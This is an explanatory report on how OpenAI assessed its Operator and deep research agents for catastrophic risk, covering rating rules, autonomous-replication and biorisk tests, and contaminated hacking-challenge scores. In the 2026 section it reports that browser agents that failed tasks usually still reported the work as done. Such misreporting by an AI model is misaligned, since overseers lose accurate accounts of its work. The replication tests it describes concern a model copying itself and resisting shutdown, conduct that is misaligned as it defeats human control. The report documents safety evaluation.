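# How OpenAI assessed Operator and deep research under its Preparedness Framework

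## The two products and the framework that rated them

In early 2025, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released its first two agents, which are AI systems that carry out a user's request step by step on their own. Operator looks at web pages in a browser and clicks and types on them much as a person does. Deep research searches the web, reads what it finds and writes a report with citations. Before each launch, OpenAI tested the model behind the product for catastrophic risk under a company policy called the Preparedness Framework.

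OpenAI found that Operator added no such risk beyond that of GPT-4o, the existing model it was built on. It rated deep research Medium, the second of four levels, in all four risk categories, and had never before rated a model Medium for cybersecurity. How much either finding means depends on what the products could do and how the framework defines its levels.

### Operator

OpenAI launched Operator on 23 January 2025 as a research preview, an early release with acknowledged limits, for Pro subscribers in the United States. *Introducing Operator* (2025) lists filling in forms and ordering groceries as typical tasks. Its model, Computer-Using Agent (CUA), combines GPT-4o's ability to interpret images with further training by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful attempts. CUA receives the pixels on the screen and sends back virtual mouse and keyboard actions,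 so it does not need the special programming interfaces that programs for automating websites often rely on.

Operator works in a loop, which OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) divides into perception, reasoning and action. The system takes a screenshot and adds it to the model's context, the text and images available to the model at that moment. The model then generates a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning in words, drawing on current and past screenshots and its earlier actions. It then clicks, scrolls or types. The system takes a screenshot of the changed page, and the loop repeats. In a grocery order, Operator might find the search box on one pass, type "bananas" into it on the next, and pick a product from the results on a third.

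The loop ends when the model treats the task as complete or needs something from the user. OpenAI trained CUA to pause for approval before actions with outside effects, such as submitting an order or sending an email. Operator asks the user to take over the browser to enter passwords and payment details, and it takes no screenshots while the user types.

CUA was good for its time but still unreliable. On OSWorld, which tests control of a whole operating system, OpenAI measured a success rate of 38.1%, compared with 72.4% for people. On WebArena, which uses offline imitations of shops, forums and similar sites, CUA reached 58.1% and people 78.2%. It scored higher, at 87%, on WebVoyager, which uses live sites but mostly simple tasks. OpenAI also published a few informal trials, with ten attempts at each task. Operator built a Spotify playlist of 1990s songs every time. It found a townhouse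 that met conditions on price, size and energy efficiency three times in ten. It succeeded in a search for a concert venue eight times when the prompt explained which filters to use and three times when it did not. These figures are relevant to risk as well as usefulness, because a model that often fails at a property search is also poorly suited to carrying out a long, harmful task without supervision.

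### Deep research

Deep research followed on 2 February 2025, again for Pro subscribers first, with a limit of 100 queries a month. A user types a question, attaches files if they help, and can then leave while the product prepares a report, which takes between 5 and 30 minutes according to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025). The product ran on an early version of o3 that OpenAI had adapted for browsing. OpenAI had not yet released o3, a reasoning model that works through a problem in a chain of thought before it answers.

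The deep research model also works in a loop. It runs a search, opens and scrolls through pages, reads text, images and PDF files, and changes direction when a source is useless or points to something better. When a question calls for calculation, it writes and runs Python code. One sample question in OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the report on the product's safety tests and risk ratings, concerns the average rainfall in three American states in July 2023. To answer it, the model has to find the figures on the web and then compute the average. The code runs in a sandbox, a sealed environment without internet access, so only the browsing tool can access the web. The model then writes up its findings and cites particular sentences or passages from its sources.

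OpenAI taught the model these habits by reinforcement learning on browsing tasks. Some tasks had a known correct answer, while others were open-ended and came with a rubric listing the points a good response should cover. A separate reasoning model graded the attempts against the answer or the rubric.

Deep research scored much higher than earlier models, at least on tests that reward looking things up. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of more than 3,000 expert-level questions in over 100 subjects, the deep research model answered 26.6% correctly, compared with 9.1% for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The comparison somewhat favours the newer model, because OpenAI gave it a browser and Python for the test. Throughout the risk assessment, a high score may likewise reflect what the model can work out or only what it can find. OpenAI also acknowledged that deep research sometimes made up facts,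 had trouble telling authoritative sources from rumour and often failed to convey its uncertainty.

The two agents had nearly opposite limits. Operator could log in to websites and fill in and submit forms, but it could not do a deep analysis or write a detailed report. Deep research could do both, but it could not operate a website or get past a login page. The obvious dangers are that Operator takes a harmful action on a live site and that deep research gathers harmful knowledge from scattered pages and organizes it.

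On 3 February, a day after launching deep research, OpenAI added a note to its announcement saying it had identified the model as Medium risk. It published the system card 23 days after the launch, on 25 February, the same day it opened deep research to its larger group of Plus subscribers.

### What became of them

Operator lasted about half a year under its own name. On 17 July 2025, OpenAI merged Operator and deep research into ChatGPT agent, which had a visual browser like Operator's, a text browser for faster reading, and a terminal for running commands. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) explains that many requests people brought to Operator were really research questions, and that neither product could do the other's part of a task. By then, Operator ran on a version of CUA that OpenAI had built on o3 instead of GPT-4o.

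According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent*, that product is also no longer available, the old Operator website is closed, and users should turn to ChatGPT Work. OpenAI introduced Work, an agent for longer tasks, on 9 July 2026. Like Operator and ChatGPT agent, Work can complete tasks on websites. Since 25 August 2026, its browser has been able to do this on some websites that require a login, and it asks for confirmation before a payment or a reservation, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*.

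OpenAI kept deep research as a separate option after the merger. It moved the feature to a newer model in February 2026, as reported in TechCity's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Deep Research with GPT-5.2*, and in September 2026 also made it available inside Work. The February 2025 ratings cover the o3-based model that deep research no longer uses, so they are of little use for judging the current product.

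### Four categories and four levels

Both assessments followed OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the first version of the policy, which OpenAI adopted on 18 December 2023 and replaced with version 2 in April 2025. The beta version covers only catastrophic risk, meaning harm on the scale of hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or the death or severe injury of many people. It does not cover smaller harms such as a rude answer or a mistaken purchase.

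OpenAI tracked four categories of risk. Cybersecurity covers the use of a model to break into or disrupt computer systems. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Persuasion covers a model's ability to change what people believe or do. Model autonomy covers a model's ability to act, obtain resources and improve AI systems without human direction, which could make misuse easier to scale and the model harder to shut down. Each category has its own rating of Low, Medium, High or Critical, and a rise in any one is enough to trigger the framework's procedures, whatever the ratings in the others.

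Medium and High are the levels that matter for products released in 2025. In paraphrase, OpenAI defined them as follows.

| Category | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Makes attackers much more productive (for example, more than twofold time savings) at key tasks such as turning a known exploit into an attack, moving through a network or avoiding detection | Using tools but no human help, finds and demonstrates valuable exploits against well-defended targets; or carries out a whole operation from a detailed strategy |
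| CBRN | Gives people who are already experts meaningfully better help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a new kind of threat; or gives anyone with basic training in the field meaningfully better help, enough to create a CBRN threat |
| Persuasion | Produces content about as persuasive as typical human writing or conversation, such as an op-ed in a reputable newspaper | Produces content as persuasive as the work of someone able to bring about change across a whole country |
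| Model autonomy | Reliably completes varied chains of actions and acquires resources, such as a rented cloud server; or, with basic supporting software, does well-specified coding tasks in a small, self-contained project | Does open-ended, novel machine-learning work on a production codebase that would be a significant step towards a model improving itself |

In cybersecurity, OpenAI left the mere discovery of a weakness out of its lower threshold, reasoning that the damage comes from building an exploit and using it against a target. In the CBRN category, Medium and High differ mainly in who receives the help. Helping an expert plan an attack more quickly belongs under Medium, whereas enabling a student with one introductory biology course to make a weapon belongs under High. The baseline for Low is what a person could already do with textbooks and a search engine, which is an awkward comparison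 for a product that is partly a very good search tool. A model can reach Medium on autonomy by two separate routes, and the coding route is much less demanding.

OpenAI called its thresholds speculative and expected to revise them. They all describe effects in the world, which no laboratory test measures directly. To judge before release whether a model would double a working hacker's speed, for example, OpenAI can only test it on tasks that resemble parts of the hacker's work and infer the rest.

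### What a rating permits

OpenAI gives each category two scores from the same set of tests. The pre-mitigation score measures a version of the model without safety measures. Under the framework, it should reflect the worst case known to OpenAI, including versions fine-tuned (given extra training) for a particular misuse. The post-mitigation score measures the model with its safeguards in place. For deep research, the pre-mitigation model was an unreleased research version without the launched product's safety training. Comparing the two versions helps separate what a model can do from what it will do. If a model can explain how to grow a pathogen but refuses every question about it, its low post-mitigation score depends entirely on it continuing to refuse.

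The framework sets three rules based on these scores. If a model reaches High before mitigation in any category, OpenAI must harden its security to prevent anyone from stealing the model and removing its safeguards. OpenAI may deploy a model only if every post-mitigation score is Medium or below, and may continue developing it only if every such score is High or below. These rules were in force when the two agents came out. On 7 February 2025, five days after deep research launched, OpenAI (2025) restated the limit on development in an update on its voluntary safety commitments.

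Only a rating of High or above can therefore block a release. None of the three rules takes effect when a model moves from Low to Medium, so the first Medium rating for cybersecurity was less of a barrier than it may sound. OpenAI did cite deep research's Medium ratings among its reasons for strengthening safeguards and monitoring, but it chose those measures itself. A model rated High before mitigation can still be released if safeguards lower its rating to Medium, and OpenAI noted that restricting access to trusted parties might count as such a safeguard.

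OpenAI's Preparedness team designs and runs the tests and reports the results. The Safety Advisory Group, whose members come from different parts of the company, weighs the evidence and recommends what to do. Its chair then sends the case for a decision to the leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive names. Leadership appoints the group's members in consultation with the board of directors, and may act without waiting for the group's advice. The board receives the documents and is the only body that can reverse leadership's decision.

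The deep research system card describes a larger role for the advisory group, in which it determines the risk level in each category. The two accounts are compatible if leadership normally accepts the group's view. In both accounts, the people who set the rating work for the company that wants to release the product. The beta framework does provide for independent outside audits of the tests, at intervals the advisory group sets or when leadership or the board requests them.

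### From test scores to a rating

The definitions describe effects in the world, while the tests produce percentages, so OpenAI connects them with indicators. These are tests for which the Preparedness team has decided in advance what risk level a given score would suggest. The beta framework gives examples of possible tests, including one that compares trained biologists using only a search engine with others using a search engine and a GPT model. It has placeholders instead of scores, so the published policy set no numerical thresholds.

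OpenAI explains that when a model meets an indicator threshold or seems to be approaching one, the Safety Advisory Group analyses the data further and then determines whether the model has reached the level. This step is justified because a model with a browser may pass a published test by finding the answers online, and a multiple-choice quiz on laboratory technique is a limited test of practical skill. However, outsiders cannot derive the rating from the scores, even if they know all of them, so they have to trust the group's judgement or argue with its stated reasons.

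OpenAI also warns that its results are a lower bound on what a model can do, because other methods could bring out abilities that its tests missed. Someone else might write better prompts, fine-tune the model further, allow longer rollouts (a rollout is one complete attempt at a task) or build better scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and instructions. OpenAI tried several of these methods itself, and ran deep research both with and without browsing. It repeated the warning in nearly the same words five months later in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025).

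The warning that scores are a "lower bound" on a model's ability matters little when a rating is well below the next threshold. It matters a good deal when a score falls just short, because the model's true ability may be above the threshold. Scores can also be too high when a model with browsing finds answers online, so "lower bound" fits best where the testers have ruled out such leaks.

OpenAI reports 95% confidence intervals for pass@1, the share of tasks a model solves in a single attempt. It computes them by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing random samples from the recorded attempts at each problem and measuring how much the overall score varies. The set of problems stays the same, so the intervals reflect variation between attempts but not the chance that a different set of problems would have been easier or harder. OpenAI warned that the intervals can be too narrow for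 small test sets, especially when a model almost never or almost always solves a problem. For example, a model with a 20% chance of solving a problem will fail four attempts in a row about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). The samples then contain only failures for that problem, so the calculation treats the model's success rate on it as exactly zero.

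## How Operator's rating was derived from GPT-4o's

OpenAI assessed Operator by comparing CUA, the model behind it, with GPT-4o, which already had ratings from August 2024. In this method, evaluators start from the base model's ratings, consider what the new training and tools might add to each risk, and test for those additions. If they find none, the old ratings stand. In two sentences near the end of its launch post on CUA, OpenAI said it had evaluated the model against the risks in the Preparedness Framework, "including scenarios involving autonomous replication and biorisk tooling", and had found no incremental risk over GPT-4o.

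Deriving Operator's rating from GPT-4o's is reasonable because learning to click through websites should not teach a model much biology or make its op-eds more convincing, so repeating every test would mostly reproduce old results. But the new rating depends on the quality of GPT-4o's assessment, which predates the visual browser.

### What OpenAI had found about GPT-4o

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) rates the model borderline Medium for persuasion and Low in the other three categories. The Safety Advisory Group recommended these pre-mitigation ratings after reviewing the results. OpenAI took the highest of the four as the overall rating, so GPT-4o counted as a Medium-risk model.

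| Category | Rating | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low | Given ten attempts at each of 172 hacking exercises, GPT-4o solved 19% of those at high-school level, none at college level and 1% at professional level |
| CBRN (biological threats) | Low | Experts and novices answered questions about creating a biological threat, using the internet, GPT-4o or a version trained not to refuse; on a separate test of practical laboratory knowledge, GPT-4o scored 69% |
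| Persuasion | Medium (borderline) | GPT-4o's articles and chatbots were no more persuasive than professional human writing overall, but beat it in 3 of 12 comparisons |
| Model autonomy | Low | GPT-4o completed none of the full replication tasks in 100 trials |

The autonomy result matters most for an agent with a browser. OpenAI gave GPT-4o suitable tools in a text-only environment and set it tasks that a model would need to master to run copies of itself. In one, it had to use a cloud computing account to load an open-source language model and make it answer requests. GPT-4o often managed single steps, such as creating login keys or logging in to a virtual machine, but then lost a lot of time debugging simple mistakes. A few attempts passed the automatic grader but failed when people checked them. In one of these, GPT-4o had started the right kind of web server without running the language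 model behind it.

OpenAI therefore based its Low rating for autonomy on what GPT-4o failed to do, explaining that the model could not "robustly take autonomous actions". Zero successes in 100 trials is also consistent with a low but nonzero success rate. If the trials were independent and equally hard, a model with a true success rate of 3% would still fail all 100 about one time in twenty.

### Why replication and biology

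The launch post doesn't explain the choice of scenarios, but the gaps in GPT-4o's assessment suggest a reason. In version 2 of the framework, OpenAI defines autonomous replication and adaptation as the ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, acquire the resources to keep going, and commit illegal acts that together cause severe harm. Many of those resources are sold on ordinary websites, where buyers fill in sign-up and payment forms. OpenAI gave GPT-4o an account at the start of the cloud task, but an agent that can see and click on web pages might try to open one itself.

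A similar gap existed in biology. OpenAI's published tests of GPT-4o measured whether the model could answer questions or help a person answer them, but someone planning an attack also has to obtain materials. Version 2 of the framework describes biological tests of both the information a system provides and its ability to use relevant tools, such as to order precursor materials (the ingredients for making something else) online. OpenAI refers readers to its system cards for o1 and Operator for more on such tests. "Biorisk tooling" in the January post therefore very probably refers to tasks that measure whether a model can carry out a purchasing step.

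It makes sense to test a whole scenario here, not just the browser, because the danger comes from combining knowledge of what a project requires with the ability to buy it. Separate tests of knowledge and of clicking would miss this, since a model may have the knowledge with no means of buying anything, and a simple shopping program can buy almost anything without knowing what to look for.

A browser adds less risk in the other two categories, persuasion and cybersecurity, though it adds some. Posting an article on a forum spreads it without making it more persuasive. Cybersecurity is a closer call, because many attacks go through web pages. However, OpenAI had already tested GPT-4o's hacking with a command line and Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with attack tools, and those would usually help a hacker more than a browser would. OpenAI may also have tested more than the two scenarios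 it named, since its launch post introduced them with the word "including".

### How much depended on weak performance

The launch post gives no scores for either scenario, so it is unclear why OpenAI found no incremental risk. CUA may have lacked the skill to finish the tasks, or it may have refused them, since OpenAI had trained it to turn down many harmful requests. A pre-mitigation score would help distinguish these explanations.

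CUA's public test results make lack of skill at least a plausible explanation. It scored 38.1% on OSWorld, well above the previous best of 22.0% but only about half the human score. It scored 58.1% on WebArena, one point above the best specialized browsing agent, and 87% on WebVoyager, which equalled the best. Precise typing was a particular weakness. When OpenAI asked CUA to enter and format text in an unfamiliar HTML editor, it succeeded in four out of ten attempts. Setting up a server by typing commands into a web page would require the same precision, and small errors would matter more.

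Outside researchers found that even the 87% overstated Operator's ability. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) built a crude agent that could only run a Google search and look for the answer on a page it returned. It solved 51 of 100 sampled WebVoyager tasks. Human graders passed 61.3% of Operator's attempts at the researchers' own, harder set of 300 tasks across 136 websites. More than half of Operator's errors involved filters and sorting, often because it overlooked a number or date in the instructions or applied the wrong range. It also rechecked the requirements as it went and corrected filters it had missed, so it took about 2.6 times as many steps as a person needed.

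Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (*Emergence WebVoyager*, 2026) repaired the original test instead. They replaced outdated dates, specified which website the agent had to use and removed questions that a model could answer from memory. Operator then succeeded on 68.6% of tasks, ranging from 100% on Apple's site to 35% on Booking.com. Most of the team works for Emergence AI, which makes its own web agent, but the result is close to that of Xue and colleagues. The Booking.com score is more relevant to acquiring resources, which tends to involve calendars, filters and long forms.

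Such error rates are a much better argument for a Low rating on autonomy than for a Low rating on help to a determined human, unless failed attempts take a lot of time or money or attract attention. Suppose a harmful project needs five web tasks in a row and an agent has a 61.3% chance of completing each. It gets through all five about 9% of the time (0.613⁵). That would be a poor record for a model acting without supervision, which is the concern in the autonomy category. But a person who can start again after each failure would have about an 84% chance of at least one complete success in 20 independent attempts. A person could also take over at the step where the agent gets stuck.

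### Computer use by 2026

Models now use computers well enough that clumsiness no longer offers any reassurance. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* (March 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 scored 75.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the test on which CUA had scored 38.1%, and puts human performance at 72.4%. GPT-5.4 also scored 92.8%, using only screenshots, on the 300-task set where Operator had reached 61.3%. The top system in Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results, had reached 90.2% by August.

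Routine office work in a browser is now nearly solved. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) reports scores of 98% for the best models on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The models saw only screenshots and acted only through clicks and keystrokes. They lost few points, mostly by misreading the page, and when they did, they usually still reported the work as done.

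Long projects remain harder. On OSWorld 2.0, a more demanding successor to OSWorld, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol 65.7%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Astra was also faster, taking about 40 minutes over each task where Sol took about 75. These scores give credit for unfinished work. In a separate run by Snorkel AI, a co-author of the benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol fully completed 27% of the tasks, according to Steel's results page, *OSWorld 2.0*.

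A developer assessing a browser agent today could not expect it to fail at an ordinary sign-up or order form, and would have to rely on the agent's other limits or on safeguards. OpenAI already relies on safeguards in cybersecurity, where it treats GPT-5.4 as having High capability and releases it with monitoring and access controls.

### The move to o3

On 23 May 2025, OpenAI replaced the GPT-4o-based model in Operator with one based on o3. Developers who used CUA through OpenAI's API stayed on the GPT-4o version. Version 2 of the framework was in force by then. It tracked three categories (biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and no longer had Low and Medium levels. OpenAI (2025) had already assessed o3 under version 2 in a system card of 16 April and found that it did not reach High in any of the three categories.

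In a five-page addendum to that card, OpenAI (2025) wrote that o3 Operator "inherits" these "Below High" levels. Its reasons were that the model had received little training beyond o3's own, much of it to teach when to refuse or ask for confirmation, and that it had no native access to a coding environment or terminal. As a check, OpenAI ran its biological tests on the new model, which scored below o3. It also reran the tests of refusals, confirmations and resistance to planted instructions that it had used on the earlier version. These tests concern everyday harms more than catastrophic ones.

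In cybersecurity, Operator's lack of a terminal is a strong argument for relying on the base model's rating, because OpenAI had tested the base model with better tools than the product offered. With Kali Linux and a command line, o3 solved 59% of the professional-level hacking exercises in 12 attempts per exercise, whereas Operator had to work from screenshots of web pages. However, Operator lacks only a "native" terminal. Some cloud services provide a command line inside a web page, so a user who logged in to one could give o3 Operator a terminal, though it would have to read the output from screenshots.

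The change of base model still mattered a great deal. GPT-4o had solved 1% of professional-level exercises, on a different set and with ten attempts instead of twelve. Even allowing for those differences, Operator's new base model was far more capable at hacking, while the product looked much the same to its users. The rating did not reflect this change because "Below High" covers both Low and Medium from the beta framework. Under that framework, OpenAI had rated deep research, which ran on an early version of o3, Medium in all four categories.

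Biology was the sensible place for an extra check because o3 came closest to High there. OpenAI had warned in April that several tests showed its models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. The addendum reports that o3 Operator scored lower than o3, but not by how much or which versions of the two models OpenAI compared. The choice of version could decide the result. On one set of long-form questions, the release version of o3 refused every question about operational planning, while a "helpful-only" version, trained to answer even unsafe requests, scored above 20% at every stage. If o3 Operator refused more often than the version of o3 it was compared with, its lower score would be weak evidence that it knew less.

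A larger gap is that the addendum reports no new test of ordering materials, which would have combined o3's greater knowledge with Operator's browser. In January, OpenAI had tested a browser agent with GPT-4o's knowledge, and in May it compared the biological knowledge of o3 Operator with that of o3. The four biological tests in o3's system card consist only of questions. The addendum also reports no replication test for the new model. By then, OpenAI had moved replication from the tracked categories to a list of risks for further research.

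### When a rating can be inherited

Inheriting a base model's rating works best when the developer has tested the base model with tools at least as powerful as the product's, the extra training teaches nothing relevant to the risk, and the base model is far below the threshold. Version 2 of the framework presumes this kind of inheritance for fine-tuned models unless there is reason to suspect a significant increase in capability.

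Neither version of Operator met all these conditions. The January model had a new tool that OpenAI's published GPT-4o tests had not covered, and had undergone substantial reinforcement learning to use it. However, GPT-4o was so far below High in cybersecurity and autonomy that even a sizeable gain would have left Operator below that level. The May model had little new training and weaker tools than its base, but its base was only just below High in biology.

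When a model is close to a threshold, tools alone can change its rating. Browsing raised the score of the release version of o3 by 7% on an unpublished multiple-choice test of laboratory know-how from OpenAI and the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific. Better elicitation, or drawing out more of what a model can already do, can have a similar effect. OpenAI first reported that GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, scored 64.7% on OSWorld-Verified. The same model later reached 74.0% with a setting that preserved the full resolution of its screenshots. CUA's OSWorld score also rose when OpenAI allowed it more steps.

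Gains like these affect every product built on the same model. In version 2, OpenAI commits to reassessing its tests as elicitation methods improve. For a product with an inherited rating, that means reassessing the base model too, because a technique that reveals more ability in o3 may also do so in o3 Operator.

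## Why deep research was rated Medium for cybersecurity

OpenAI had not published a rating for the early version of o3 behind deep research, so it tested the new model's hacking ability directly. It used capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs), in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a secret string called the flag.

The released deep research model solved 47% of the professional-level capture-the-flag challenges without web access and 70% with it. OpenAI concluded that the model advanced the exploitation of real-world vulnerabilities enough to indicate Medium risk, but not High. That conclusion is fairly sound, but the scores are less direct evidence for it than they seem, because the model often found the answers online when it could browse, and the challenges leave out much of what a real attack involves.

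### The challenges and the scores

OpenAI chose more than 100 publicly available challenges, each with a working environment and at least a rough solution. They fell into four main types and a miscellaneous group. In web challenges, the flag is on a virtual machine running vulnerable software, which the solver has to exploit over a network to run code on the machine. In reverse-engineering challenges, the solver takes apart a program to find a weakness that leads to the flag. In binary and network exploitation challenges, the solver looks for inputs that make a running program reveal the flag. In cryptography challenges, the flag is either encrypted or guarded by a remote system that uses cryptography.

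A cybersecurity expert at OpenAI sorted the challenges by hand into high-school, collegiate and professional levels. For every collegiate and professional challenge, and for most of the high-school ones, OpenAI required a solution that chained two or more exploitation steps and couldn't simply be copied from a textbook.

The model worked in Kali Linux, the operating system with attack tools that OpenAI had also used to test GPT-4o. Supporting software passed the model's commands to the machine and returned the output, so the model could adjust its approach. In a typical web challenge, a solver might scan the server for open services, notice that a login form passes text straight to a database, enter text that exposes a password, and use the password to reach the flag. OpenAI ran each challenge 16 times, with and without browsing. For the runs without browsing, it checked that every challenge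 was still solvable and downloaded the required software packages in advance, because a missing package could have been mistaken for a lack of skill.

The main score is pass@12, the share of challenges solved at least once in 12 attempts.

| Level | Without browsing | With browsing |
|---|---|---|
| High school | 82% | 92% |
| Collegiate | 55% | 91% |
| Professional | 47% | 70% |

These results come from the post-mitigation model, the version OpenAI launched, so its safety training did not stop it from breaking into the test systems. This is unsurprising, because students and security professionals solve CTFs as legitimate practice, and a model that refused to help would be less useful to them.

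Both sets of scores were far above those of o3-mini (a smaller reasoning model), o1 and GPT-4o on the collegiate and professional challenges. At the collegiate level, deep research without browsing scored nearly three times as high as o1, which implies a score of roughly 19% for o1. Part of the gap may come from changes to the test. OpenAI took the o1 and GPT-4o scores from earlier system cards, which used slightly older sets of challenges, and it had since fixed startup problems and other bugs in fewer than 10% of the challenges. These fixes explain only a small part of the difference unless most of the bugs were in collegiate challenges. If the fixes were spread evenly across levels, o1 would have gained less than ten percentage points even by solving every repaired challenge.

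### What twelve attempts measure

If a model solves a challenge with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. This chance rises quickly with k. A model that succeeds one time in five has a 93% chance of at least one success in 12 attempts.

On professional-level challenges, OpenAI found that deep research with browsing succeeded on 29.6% of single attempts and had a pass@12 of 70%. If every challenge had a 29.6% success rate, all twelve attempts would fail only 1.5% of the time (0.704¹²), and pass@12 would be about 98.5%. The lower measured figure suggests that success rates varied between challenges, so a high pass@12 needs careful reading.

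The model's successes must therefore have been concentrated in some of the challenges. In the simplest pattern that fits both figures, the model never solves 30% of the challenges and succeeds on about 42% of its attempts at the rest. The real spread was probably more uneven, with some challenges solved almost every time and others only once or twice. Either way, 70% is not an attacker's chance of breaking into any particular system in 12 tries, because the attacker would almost certainly get into some systems, while more attempts would help very little on others.

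As with Operator's web tasks, a low success rate is less reassuring when failures have few consequences. Someone with a copy of the target software can let a model fail repeatedly without being noticed. On a live network, each failure may set off an alarm or lock an account, so the single-attempt score, pass@1, is the better guide there. OpenAI made the more cautious choice and compared its risk thresholds with pass@12, which counts a task as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds.

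OpenAI's description leaves unclear how it calculated pass@12 from the 16 rollouts. A common method is to average over every possible group of 12. This counts a challenge solved once in 16 attempts as 75% solved, because three-quarters of the groups include the successful attempt, and a challenge solved twice as 95% solved. But OpenAI writes that it recorded pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts". If that means the most favourable 12 attempts, a single success in 16 was enough for full credit. The difference affects only challenges that the model rarely solved, but those include the hardest ones it could solve.

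### Answers found online

CTF players often publish write-ups explaining how they solved a challenge. Since OpenAI had chosen public challenges, a model with a browser could look for the write-up instead of attacking the system. OpenAI saw deep research find crucial steps or complete flags this way in many rollouts. It calls this contamination, meaning that the score is too high because the model looked up information it was supposed to work out.

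Some cases of contamination were easy to recognize, such as when the model opened a published solution and copied the flag. Others were less clear, because the model might come across a partial write-up or the challenge's source code without having searched for a solution. It might also search for a solution and find only write-ups of different challenges. OpenAI does not count this as contamination, which is sensible because human hackers also learn from old exercises and could apply the same lessons to a new target.

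OpenAI estimated the effect by removing the attempts in which the post-mitigation model had found hints or solutions and recalculating the success rate. It used pass@1 for this comparison because some challenges no longer had 12 valid attempts. The last column below is an estimate from the two published rates, not an OpenAI figure.

| Level | All attempts with browsing | After removing contaminated attempts | Estimated share of successes that used online hints |
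|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 62.9% | 59.1% | 15% |
| Collegiate | 56.8% | 39.0% | 51% |
| Professional | 29.6% | 17.7% | 49% |

The estimate assumes that OpenAI removed only successful attempts and pooled the results of all the challenges at each level. Out of 1,000 collegiate attempts, 568 would succeed. OpenAI would have to remove 292 of those successes to bring the success rate down to 39% (276 of 708 attempts), so about half (51%) of the original successes would have relied on material from the web.

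The true share may be higher. OpenAI says it removed attempts in which the model found hints, and some of those attempts presumably failed anyway. Removing failures raises the success rate of the remaining attempts, so OpenAI would have had to remove even more successes to reach 39%. Averaging the success rates of individual challenges, instead of pooling all attempts, could move the estimate in either direction.

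Contamination had much less effect at the high-school level, possibly because the model could often solve those challenges before it needed to look anything up. At the other two levels, the correction removed most or all of the apparent benefit of browsing. At every level, the corrected success rates with and without browsing were within the margin of error. OpenAI concluded that browsing might not meaningfully improve the model's hacking ability, and that most of the gain in its scores came from contamination.

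### The limits of filtering

Removing contaminated attempts does not show how the model would have performed without the hints, because attempts in which a model searches for help may differ from those in which it does not.

Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at one challenge. It finds the flag unaided in eight of them. In the other eight, it gets stuck and searches the web, and it finds the answer online in six of those attempts. The raw success rate is 14 out of 16, or 88%. Removing the six contaminated attempts leaves eight successes out of ten, or 80%, although the model solved the challenge unaided only half the time. The corrected rate is still too high because the model had got stuck in all six of the removed attempts.

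The bias can also make a model look weaker than it is. A model that searches as soon as it starts will sometimes read hints for problems it would have solved without them. If the testers discard those successes but keep failed attempts in which the model saw the same hints, its measured success rate will be too low. This would be a small problem in OpenAI's analysis if the company removed the failures too, as its description suggests.

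Filtering also changes the mix of challenges. A famous challenge with dozens of write-ups may lose nearly all its attempts, so a pooled average gives more weight to obscure challenges, which could be easier or harder. The method also depends on testers recognizing hints, and they may miss a useful remark deep in a forum thread.

The runs without browsing avoid these problems, since there was nothing to filter. They are the best evidence of what deep research could do on its own, although they may still be partly contaminated. Public write-ups can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then recall them without browsing. OpenAI calls keeping test questions and answers out of the training data an important step against contamination, but its cybersecurity results include no separate check for memorized solutions.

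Even so, the filtered comparison is weak evidence that browsing does not help an attacker. The true rates may differ even if the measured ones fall within each other's margin of error, and a bias in the filter could hide a real benefit. The choice of test also matters, because CTF targets are usually built for the exercise and there may be little about them online apart from the write-ups. Real targets often run well-known software, and security researchers publish descriptions of its flaws, sometimes with working code. Turning a known exploit into an attack is one of the tasks in OpenAI's definition of Medium, and it normally involves looking things up. Browsing did raise deep research's score on an unpublished set of virology questions, where the model found useful information but no answer key.

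### Contamination in later tests

Researchers now call this problem search-time contamination, because it happens while the model is taking the test rather than during training. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) divides it into three levels. Benchmark metadata leakage occurs when URLs in search results reveal the test's name or the question's number. Question-context leakage gives the agent background that narrows its search. In explicit answer leakage, the agent retrieves the question with its correct answer, which reduces the task to a lookup and invalidates the result.

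The distinction is useful for CTFs. A published flag is explicit answer leakage, and a partial write-up fits question-context leakage. Benchmark metadata leakage is subtler, but a search result that reveals a competition's name and year could lead a model to the write-ups. OpenAI was right to include hints, because counting only copied flags would miss much of the problem.

In February 2025, OpenAI was working on two remedies. The first was to block sites that contained answers and build classifiers (programs that sort content automatically) to measure the remaining contamination. The second was to create tests whose solutions had never been online. A blocklist is quick to set up but will miss copies of an answer on unlisted sites. Unpublished tests are more reliable, but they cost more to make and leave outsiders with less to check.

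OpenAI has since tried to keep its tests fresh. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop exploits from known vulnerabilities. Concerned about contamination, OpenAI then built an internal version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also discovered two previously unknown vulnerabilities during the test and used them in an attack. This is stronger evidence of skill than any score on a public test, because there was no published solution for the model to find or remember.

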